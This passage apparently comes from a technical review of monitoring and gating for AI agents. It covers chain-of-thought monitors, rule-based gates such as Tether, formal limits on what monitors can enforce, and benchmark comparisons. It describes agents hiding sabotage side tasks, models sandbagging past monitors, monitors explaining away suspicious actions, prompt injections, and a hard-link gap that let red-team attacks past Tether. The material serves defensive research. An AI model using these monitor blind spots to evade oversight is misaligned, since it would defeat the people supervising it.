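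Some of the misses show why actions alone may not be enough. One side task was to count the odd numbers in a short list, which a model can do entirely in its reasoning before writing anything to a file. In another run, the agent had to copy a phrase into a file while trying to extract a password from a second model. It tried the phrase as a password, then noted it down as a candidate. Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. Monitors also often identified strange behaviour but gave it an innocent explanation. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, saw an agent run a program that searches for security holes and concluded that this might be part of the main task.

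METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models, found that access to an agent's reasoning is especially important for detecting deliberately poor work. Its best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad behaviour they were looking for, at a 5% false-positive rate.

These catch rates would not carry over directly to production. With a million runs, a 5% false-positive rate means about 50,000 false alerts, so a company would need a stricter threshold and would catch less. METR's agents also rarely used clever methods to hide the side task, and better prompting or training might make them much harder to catch.

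Anthropic seems to have found the opposite with auto mode, where its classifier got worse at spotting overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. The results may differ because the kind of misbehaviour differed. METR had told its agents to conceal a task, so their reasoning often mentioned it. An overeager agent has nothing to conceal and tends to argue that the user would approve, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because the first can catch a harmful action that follows innocent-looking reasoning and the second can catch a harmful plan behind innocent-looking actions.

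*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions in practical settings. It also warns that different training methods, different data or simply larger models could reduce this advantage.

Charnock and colleagues collect some early signs of this. OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and has more control over the content of its reasoning. When asked to, it can deliberately do badly on a test without alerting even monitors designed to detect that. Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce it regardless of what it goes on to do. Anthropic found that a technical error had done something similar by basing rewards partly on the model's reasoning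 in 8% of training episodes. Future models might also reason in a form that people cannot read.

OpenAI nevertheless uses monitors of this kind to look for risky actions and misalignment while it trains and evaluates Astra, according to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. The post calls reading a model's reasoning one of the most promising ways to detect bad behaviour, but says it is unclear how much such monitors will catch.

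### Two cheaper designs

Two recent designs make monitoring cheaper and work without access to the agent's reasoning. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested one of them, which scores each tool call against written rules about matters such as permanently deleting data or reading passwords. A "decision model" takes the tool call and a list of questions drawn from those rules, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Ordinary code then combines the probabilities and decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user.

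Beno, who works for a company that sells such a product, compared 22 of these models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls, holding back 1,108 of the calls for the main results. With one-sentence rules, Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of violations in the held-back calls but would also have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule does and does not cover, the model detected 98.2% of violations and would have interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. A typical check took 120 milliseconds, and 1,000 checks cost $0.46.

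The interruption rate was high at the start because the model checked every call against 23 rules, and a false alarm from any one of them is enough to interrupt the agent. Each rule wrongly fired on only about 2.5% of the calls to which it did not apply.

The examples may help less in real use than in the test, because language models wrote and labelled the test calls, and the labels follow the same detailed boundaries that the examples spell out. A model without the examples could be marked wrong for reading a rule reasonably but more narrowly. The improvement largely held on 320 calls from situations that Beno devised later, where Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%. A more basic limitation is that the models in the main test saw one call at a time, without the user's request or the earlier steps, so they could not have caught the refund agent's leak.

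The other design makes it easier to check old runs against new policies. A company that writes a policy in June may want to know whether any agent broke it in May, and a monitor would ordinarily have to read every stored run again. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model read each run once and write a short factual account of it, called a ledger. The model has no information about later policies and is instructed to make no judgements. A second model then checks each new policy against the ledger alone.

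The tests covered 900 runs from three collections of agent tasks. In one collection, where the typical run was long, checking a single policy against a full run used about 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Writing a ledger and checking it once used 34,000, but each further check needed only about 2,100. The ledger therefore used fewer tokens from the second policy onwards, and about a fifth as many for eight policies. The saving disappears if a company can check all its policies in one reading of the full run.

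The ledger, a short account of the run, also made some checks more accurate. For policies that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a small model with the ledger scored 0.777, while a larger model with the full run scored 0.713. The score is the chance that the model rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant run, so guessing would score 0.5. Most of the gain came from the email policy. The best ledgers kept each action together with its recipient, amount or file. In the full run, a reader might have to find these details among thousands of words of tool output.

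Ledgers did worse when the evidence lay in the content of files or messages. On runs in which agents operated a computer, the small model scored 0.770 with the ledger and 0.896 with the full run. It also did worse with the ledger on two policies that required judging what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger. If a ledger records that the refund agent emailed a customer but omits the text of the email, later checks of the ledger will miss any private details in that text, so the company still needs to keep the original run.

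## What can each approach guarantee in principle?

A system that watches an agent's runs one at a time cannot enforce every requirement, however good its rules or its reviewing model. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor which observes a program step by step and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that, if violated, is violated at a definite point in a single run.

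The monitor observes only one run, so it can't take into account what the program did, or would have done, on other occasions. It also can't observe future steps, so it can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, based on those steps alone. It can therefore enforce a requirement only if each violation can be established from a finite part of a single run.

Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it blocks every send. The rule that the refund agent must not email outsiders after opening a customer file has almost the same form.

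A requirement that something eventually happens can't be enforced. Suppose the shop requires that every customer who asks about a refund eventually gets a reply. After a week of silence the agent could still reply, so no finite log can prove a violation. A 48-hour deadline makes this a safety property, because the log at hour 49 shows whether the agent replied in time. But a monitor that can only block actions still can't enforce the deadline, because blocking can't stop time from passing or produce a reply. Schneider accordingly notes that some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor.

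### Holding an action back

Many monitors can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful type, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever gets past it obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the behaviour of a program that already obeys the policy. By this standard, edit automata can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties, including some where a run falls out of compliance and later returns to it.

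Ray gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton withholds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

This works only if the gate can delay the payment. Ray considers a gate that must decide on each action at once and can't take it back. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never arrive. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have later included the confirmation, so it isn't transparent. Substituting a different action would also change a compliant run, and substituting an equivalent one would have the same effect as allowing the payment. For irreversible actions, the gate can therefore enforce only safety properties.

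Systems such as Kairos, which can delay an action's outside effects, should recover some of this power, but only where the agent can continue without the real result. If the agent needs the bank's receipt to write the confirmation, and the monitor holds the payment until it detects the confirmation, both will wait forever. An operator can often avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as requiring the confirmation before the payment. As Schneider points out, enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but it may forbid runs that the original allows.

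### Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's main theorem concerns deterministic gates whose actions carry data such as names and amounts. The gate's memory consists of a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. Such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if, and only if, the policy is a safety property and this memory is enough to tell whether the run so far is acceptable. (Ray sets aside the policy that forbids every run.)

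One half of the proof shows how to build the gate, which tracks the run's current state and refuses any action that would lead to a forbidden one. The other half shows that the gate can't enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Any such policy is violated by some endless run, even though every finite beginning of that run could still have led to a compliant one. Transparency requires the gate to allow each action in the run, because a compliant run might have begun the same way, so the gate ends up allowing the entire violation. This remains true even if the gate chooses at random.

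Ray applies this to an assistant that can send email and money. The gate can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, using one counter per recipient and day and a trusted clock to supply the date. It can also exactly enforce a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, using a single yes-or-no flag.

The theorem covers a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients only if the gate always receives a correct label for whether a text contains any. If a language model supplies the label, the gate will still apply the rule perfectly, but the label may be wrong.

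### Can a rule ever fire?

A badly written rule may never fire, so a log without violations could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the rule could not fire. A tool that determines whether any run could ever break a given rule set would help. Ray proves that this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every rule set, if the rules can use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero.

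The proof uses the fact that a simple machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Ray constructs a policy that imitates one of these machines. Each time the agent takes a "tick" action, the policy carries out the machine's next instruction, and the rule fires if the machine reaches its "halt" instruction. A general method for determining whether the rule can fire would therefore also determine whether any program eventually halts, which is undecidable. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because each action requires only one instruction.

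The question becomes decidable if the language is restricted. In the class Ray identifies, counters only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but never with another counter. One recipient's counter also has no effect on the rules for other recipients.

These restrictions leave the checker with a finite number of cases to search. Suppose the cap is $500. Once a recipient's total has passed $500, it can never come back down, so the checker can treat all higher totals as a single case. Every recipient's counter works the same way, so the checker only has to examine one of them. The memory needed for the search grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although the time may grow much faster.

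Many practical rules fit the class, including spending caps, rate limits, logging in before access and no sending after revocation. But a rule as ordinary as requiring that total refunds never exceed total sales falls outside the class, because it compares two counters. A gate can still enforce that rule, and someone may well be able to prove that it can fire, but Ray's method no longer guarantees that an automatic check will determine whether it can.

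### Violations that no single run contains

Schneider also considered information-flow policies, which restrict what an observer can infer from a program's behaviour. These are not safety properties even with a deadline, because one run doesn't show whether an output depended on a secret. Establishing that requires knowing what the output would have been with a different secret.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free at both times, and neither message mentions the interview. But the assistant's choice depends on why the user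 is busy, so a colleague who notices the pattern could learn something about the reason.

The policy requires that two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times disclose the same thing. A single run always meets this requirement because it can only be compared with itself. So a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never flags a compliant run can't flag any run, and it will miss every violation of this type, whether it uses fixed rules or the best available language model.

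Pandey and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to detect such violations has three choices:

- Accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message once the agent has read the private entries.
- Test the agent offline on pairs of cases that differ only in the private information.
- Compare runs during deployment.

Tether's information-flow labels follow the first choice, since they err on the side of false alarms. A system can also prevent the violation rather than detect it, by generating the offer from the free and busy times alone. This requires an extra execution, and the agent can't use the private details even where that would be proper.

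An experiment with nine language models illustrates the theorem. Each model judged the scheduling runs one action at a time, in ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each. Eight blocked nothing in these runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three of the 30 cases, but it also did so in one of 30 cases with no leak. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When Pandey and colleagues showed the models both runs together, eight identified the problem in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The models could mostly recognise the violation once they had the evidence. In production, however, the monitor has no matching second run, so someone would have to create one by running the agent again with the private reason changed.

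Agents also vary by chance, so two different offers may reflect a random choice and not the interview. An auditor therefore needs many runs and can reach only a statistical conclusion. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way over 80 runs and found no leak, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the replies, they found that both groups offered the same slots. The analysis had counted a word, and the replies happened to be phrased differently.

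A rule-based recorder can detect some violations that span several actions or agents. In 22 of 60 runs of another test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen3-30B shared more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With a guard that checked each action against the stated purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented it in every run and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. Similarly, if a recorder puts the actions of the bank's advisory and trading agents in one log, any forbidden exchange of information between them shows at a definite point. The scheduling leak has no such point, because it concerns what the assistant would have done in a situation that never occurred.

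### The trade-off for a fallible judge

A model-based monitor can also be wrong about the run it is monitoring. It typically gives each action a suspicion score, and the operator blocks every action that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but blocks more harmless actions.

For any given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Ray takes this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Changing the threshold or using a committee of judges with the same information cannot push false blocks below the limit, but additional information can, at least if the judge is able to use it.

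Ray tested that ability with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the action could not have told them apart. When given the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the tool-output case as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair.

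Small error rates add up over a long run. Let q be the share of steps that are violations, b the share of violations that the judge misses, and H the number of steps. The chance that a run contains at least one missed violation is

`1 − (1 − qb)^H`

Suppose 1% of steps are violations and the judge misses 10% of them. Then qb is 0.001, so each step has a 99.9% chance of passing without a missed violation. The chance that a 100-step run has no missed violations is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of these runs contain at least one. For 1,000-step runs, the share is about 63%. The judge would have to miss only about 1% of violations to reduce the share of 100-step runs with a missed violation to 1%.

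The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that one violation doesn't make another more likely, the judge's mistakes are unrelated, and blocking an action doesn't change what the agent tries next. Real violations probably cluster, since an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection may take many bad steps in a row. If all the violations were in 1% of runs, at most 1% of runs could contain a missed one. Clustering can't make the figure much worse in this example, because runs average only 0.1 missed violations each, so at most 10% of runs can contain one.

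### Certificates, and what they cost

An operator can use conformal risk control, as Ray does, to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The operator collects examples of known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough that few would be missed, with an allowance for the size of the sample. The resulting limit on missed violations holds however the judge's scores are distributed.

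The guarantee assumes that real violations resemble the examples. It is also an average over many possible samples and deployments, so it doesn't apply to any particular run. An attacker who controls some of the text a judge reads may be able to void the guarantee by making violations look harmless.

A certificate also doesn't mean that the gate is useful, since a gate that blocks everything misses nothing. Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. With a target of at most 5% missed violations, the method called for blocking everything, whichever judge was used. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the data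 don't confirm that it met the target.

The failure at 5% is because the sample was too small, not because the judges were bad. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, but the method needs at least 19 examples to set any useful threshold at that level. Longer runs need far more examples. If the operator wants at most 5% of 100-step runs to contain a missed violation and divides that risk equally among the steps, each step is allowed 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the risk, but requires a sample of runs that resembles those in deployment.

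The 78% figure isn't necessarily typical either, because the judges saw instructions without the earlier steps of a run, and some of the attackers' goals look innocent out of context. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls that were easier to tell apart, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target on average while blocking only 3% of harmless actions.

### When blocking changes the run

All of these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent usually tries something else after it is blocked. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. We couldn't distinguish the two systems using any amount of data from runs without a gate, so the only way to find out how well a gate works is to run the agent with it.

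Ray did this with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks that contained prompt injections. The agent worked through 949 runs without a gate and the same number with each of two gates:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

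The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate disrupted the agent's work much less, but its overall effect on attacks could have been due to chance. A third judge, Gemma-2-9B, didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to nine out of 144.

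Some attacks succeeded only because of a gate. Ray repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes in pairs. With the strict gate, 34 attacks that had worked before now failed, but five that had failed before now worked because a refusal had led the agent to try something else. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks stopped working and 22 started working. These results come from a weak agent that completed only a quarter of its tasks, and a stronger one might respond to refusals differently.

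A gate that remembers its own refusals can block fewer harmless proposals at the same risk limit. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, the gate had to keep the risk of an unsafe run to 5%. A gate with full memory of the first step blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. One that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

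### What Tether's proofs establish

With fixed rules, it is possible to prove things about every run that the rules allow, including runs that nobody has tested. Sistla and colleagues did this for the policy they use with Tether, which has 24 rules. Data is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and also Trusted or Untrusted. They proved seven invariants, which are statements that remain true however many allowed actions the agent takes:

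- If the agent starts without Secret data in its context, none ever gets there.
- After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't gain higher privileges.
- It can't create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exemptions.
- After it has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change any protected file except cache files, even if the task had allowed the edit.
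- Secret data stays on local machines, and Sensitive data reaches only those machines and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If the operator sets an allowlist, the agent can use the network only to reach local machines, the application's services and the hosts declared for the task.

The proofs work by induction. If an invariant holds now and no allowed action can break it, it will hold after any number of allowed actions. A language model helps write the proofs, but Lean, a separate program, checks every logical step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem. For the invariants on Secret data in the context and on data leaving the machine, the proofs follow the data from its source without relying on the labels, so they also rule out data losing its label on the way and escaping.

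Sistla and colleagues also proved some general facts about the policy language. Adding a permissive rule can't override an existing refusal, and no local rule can bypass a policy that the operator has marked as required. A refused action also leaves all labels and privileges unchanged, so an agent can't gain anything from the attempt itself.

The seven invariants concern sequences of Tether's abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". They apply to a real computer only if Tether translates each command into the right abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues call this condition the semantic contract, and tested it but did not prove it. They generated random chains of file operations and carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, such as a copying command, a series of linked programs or a direct transfer inside the operating system. They then compared Tether's labels and verdict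 with the correct ones.

They also had a language model try to break through the system on ten tasks. At first, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The hard-link gap was not a fault in the policy's rules, so a proof about the rules could not have revealed it. Other gaps may remain, since testing can't cover every way a program might move data.

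The guarantee also requires the kernel, the other software that Tether relies on, and Lean's checker, compiler and runtime to work correctly. It takes the starting labels as given. It doesn't cover a malicious edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change, or a leak like the scheduling assistant's. All seven invariants are prohibitions, so a policy that blocked every action would satisfy them. The proofs therefore don't show whether an agent can still do its work.

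## How do rules and model-based monitors compare on the same runs?

Sistla and colleagues also measured how often Tether interferes with ordinary work. They ran Tether and Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings of coding agents, some doing only their assigned task and others also doing deliberate damage. Tether caught every attack, and auto mode missed about a tenth. However, the test used only runs in which Tether could interpret every action, and Tether had better evidence about what each command did. Three other studies help separate the effect of using rules from the effect of having good evidence.

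### Tether against auto mode

The recordings come from MonitoringBenchHonest, where agents administer Linux machines, and LinuxArena, where they work on software in ten simulated production environments. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, harmful or harmless, and in the harmful runs it also had a second assignment to do damage.

Sistla and colleagues rebuilt each environment inside Tether's sandbox, imitated outside services as well as they could, and reran the recorded commands one by one. They used the same rules for every task and varied only the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts, which they took from the description of the ordinary task. They tested auto mode twice, first with its default rules and then with Tether's rules and lists added to its instructions.

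| Collection | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
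| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The false-positive ranking depends on the collection of runs. Tether blocked the fewest harmless runs in MonitoringBenchHonest, but in LinuxArena it blocked three times as many as auto mode with the policy. Auto mode with the policy has the lower combined rate only because 86% of the harmless runs come from LinuxArena. If the two collections were weighted equally, the rate would be about 3.7% for Tether and about 8.2% for auto mode with the policy.

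Nearly all the difference in recall comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. In LinuxArena, auto mode missed three attacks by default and two with the policy, too few to distinguish it reliably from Tether.

If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for every harmful one, and auto mode with the policy would block about 39.

Tether's 74 false positives had three causes. In 50 runs, the agent changed a protected file the task had not mentioned, for example while installing a package. In 7, it contacted a host not on the task's list. In the other 17, a broad command, such as a search of the whole disk, opened secret files, so Tether blocked the agent's later steps.

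Sistla and colleagues consider the refusals in the first two groups correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. On that view, only 17 of the 1,590 harmless runs (1.1%) involved a real mistake, but a user would still face an interruption in all 74.

Auto mode's false positives were mainly blocked file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. It missed some attacks because the command that launched a script did not show what the script would do. Even with the policy in its instructions, it sometimes allowed connections to hosts that were not on the allowlist. It could also give different verdicts on repeated checks of the same run.

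Adding the policy lowered auto mode's recall in MonitoringBenchHonest from 86.9% to 82.4%. Sistla and colleagues attribute the drop to auto mode's inconsistent treatment of hosts, but part of it may come from fewer accidental blocks. The rates are per run, so a harmful run presumably counts as caught even if auto mode blocked only an innocent step in it. Default auto mode blocked 35.3% of harmless runs, so it probably stopped many harmful ones by accident. If accidental blocks were as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, and unrelated to real detections, auto mode truly detected about 80% of the attacks both with and without the policy.

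### How even was the contest?

Tether's 100% recall applies only to runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay from start to finish and that contained only actions Tether models. They excluded any run with, for example, a database query or a program left running in the background. The comparison covers about 36% of the 550 harmful runs in the public release of MonitoringBenchHonest, which also contains 550 harmless runs.

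Sistla and colleagues also adjusted the policy to the benchmarks. A language model drafted the rules, the researchers tried them on benchmark runs, and the model revised them until they satisfied the seven invariants without blocking too much harmless work. The researchers do not report holding out any runs for a final test, so the results partly show how well rules can fit runs their designers have already seen. Using one set of rules across hundreds of tasks limits this effect, but a company that writes a policy for its own agents should expect more errors at first.

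The attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest probably favoured Tether too. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026) explains that human experts guided the attacking agent and that the attacks were then refined, which made them much harder for language models to detect. Nobody had refined them against Tether. The added difficulty for language models may be why auto mode did so much worse on this collection than on LinuxArena.

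Using a model to screen the harmless runs may have helped the model-based monitors. An agent without a harmful assignment can still do something alarming, so Kucukkurt and Elasky had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the 550 harmless runs and replaced the 12 most suspicious. In nine of the replaced runs, the agent had read a database key and used it in ways the task did not require. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. Removing such runs lowers the false-positive rate of any monitor that would have flagged them, though Tether's rules might also have blocked some of them.

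Sistla and colleagues also used a substitute for Anthropic's auto mode, an open-source implementation running on Claude Sonnet 5. Its 35.3% false-positive rate is per run, while the 0.4% that Anthropic reports is per tool call. The harmless runs in the full MonitoringBenchHonest collection average 24 calls, and at 0.4% per call, about 9% of runs of that length would have at least one wrongful block. The remaining difference may come from the implementation or from the tasks, since administering a machine involves more sensitive files than most programming does.

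Other model-based monitors do much better on this collection. Kucukkurt and Elasky tested six language models on the full set of 1,100 runs:

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% |

Kimi K3 had about the same recall as default auto mode and about the same false-positive rate as Tether, on a set that includes the runs Tether could not handle. Even if it had flagged all 12 replaced runs, its false-positive rate would have been only about 4.5%. Auto mode's false alarms on these tasks are therefore not typical of model-based monitors.

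Tether also required more setup than auto mode. It received lists of files and hosts for each task, while auto mode ran in its default configuration without them. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and offers auto mode as a way to avoid this work.

A more basic problem is that the comparison changed two things at once. Tether applied fixed rules to the observed effects of each command, while auto mode used a language model to judge the command's text. Tether might have done better because rules are more reliable than models, or because it had information about what the commands did. Separating these explanations would require giving a model the list of effects that Tether observed, which Sistla and colleagues did not do.

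### The same facts for rules and models

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) reports a small test that compared a set of logic rules, a conventional program that adds up risk scores, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b. Each received the same facts and had to decide whether to admit 16 tools for use by agents. Eight were ordinary tools, and eight were harmful versions with unchanged descriptions.

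The facts came in four cumulative stages: the tool's description, the system calls it made, its effects in a trial run, and an analysis of its source code. The table shows how many tools each method rejected outright, with harmful tools first and ordinary tools second.

| Facts available | Logic rules | Risk scores | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
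| Plus system calls | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Plus observed effects | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 and 2 | 8 and 5 | 7 and 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many ordinary tools as harmful ones. The model rejected nothing but warned about five of the harmful tools. Once all three had the observed effects, their totals were identical. The source code helped them reject more harmful tools, but it also revealed powerful functions in ordinary tools, such as running other programs.

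Counting only outright rejections makes the rules look more permissive than they were. The logic rules admitted all eight ordinary tools when the observed effects were available, but put restrictions on each one. The comparison also covered so few tools that one different decision would change a method's accuracy by about six percentage points.

In a second test, all three methods correctly allowed or blocked actions in all 20 cases, 12 with one step and eight with several. Ravindran and Deochake designed the cases alongside the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that each method carried out the policy as intended.

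Removing parts of the policy gave more informative results. Without explicit rules in its instructions, the language model got 15 of the 20 cases right, although it still had all the facts. It blocked four acceptable cases and allowed one that was forbidden. Without its rules about combinations of steps, the risk-scoring program still judged all the single-step cases correctly but allowed four forbidden multi-step cases. In one multi-step case, an agent reads customer records with a database tool and then updates an outside project page with another tool. The task permits each action, but together they can send private data out of the company.

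An explicit policy therefore helped the language model in Ravindran and Deochake's test, whereas in the Tether test it reduced auto mode's false positives without improving its recall. The results may differ because Ravindran and Deochake told their model what each action did, while auto mode had to work it out from the command.

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) varied the facts instead. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file has a harmless name but contains pay guidance that only managers and HR may see. Nothing in the request, the file names or the tool results reveals the restriction.

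Wu and Gong ran five language models as agents on 120 such cases, half of which involved a hidden violation, and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. A content-only check classified 68.8% of the runs correctly. A rule-based system with access to the organisation's records, including who each person was and who could see each document, classified 93.0% correctly. The agents had no access to these records, and each took the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases with a hidden violation.

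The benchmark favours rules because Wu and Gong wrote both the records and the rules, and every type of violation in it has a matching rule. A real company's records would have gaps. Still, Wu and Gong's results and ToolGuardian's both suggest that access to the right facts matters at least as much as the choice between rules and a model.

### Rules on incomplete recordings

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests rules that depend on facts nobody recorded. The researchers checked existing runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. They used five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The test involved no live agent and no model-based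 monitor.

On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. On STAC, they flagged the final harmful step in 347 attacks (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't provide a false-positive rate. Four monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 attacks, which confirms that the verdicts are reproducible but doesn't show whether the rules are good.

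The study does not report precision, the share of flagged runs that are attacks. At the AgentDojo rates, precision would be about 2.4% if 1% of runs were successful attacks. The researchers recommend the general rules for choosing runs for human review, not for blocking.

The false positives were so common mainly because AgentDojo records no approvals. A rule that requires an earlier approval for a payment therefore fires on every payment, and a simple list of risky tool names would produce the same results. In the banking tasks, where most legitimate work involves payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

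A more specific rule did better than one that flagged every payment. The specific rule flagged only payments to an account that had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking tasks, this cut the false-positive rate from 44.0% to 24.0%, while recall fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The 44.0% and 79.2% are for the general rule on moving money alone, so they are lower than the figures for all five rules together. The false-positive rates come from only 25 harmless runs by GPT-4o, but the improvement also held across other models, where the specific rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless runs that the general rule had flagged or would have flagged.

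Even simple rules can be implemented incorrectly. The researchers first identified approvals partly by looking for "ack", short for "acknowledge", in tool names. The same letters appear in "slack", so the program treated 595 calls to tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals, each of which stopped the rules from firing for the rest of its run. Correcting this raised recall on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

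The approvals are missing because of how the benchmarks were built. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In STAC, users send messages more often, but only three of the 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step. Neither collection records when actions happened or the state of the system before and after them. The researchers therefore couldn't use these runs to test a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old, and had to write their own logs to try out such rules.

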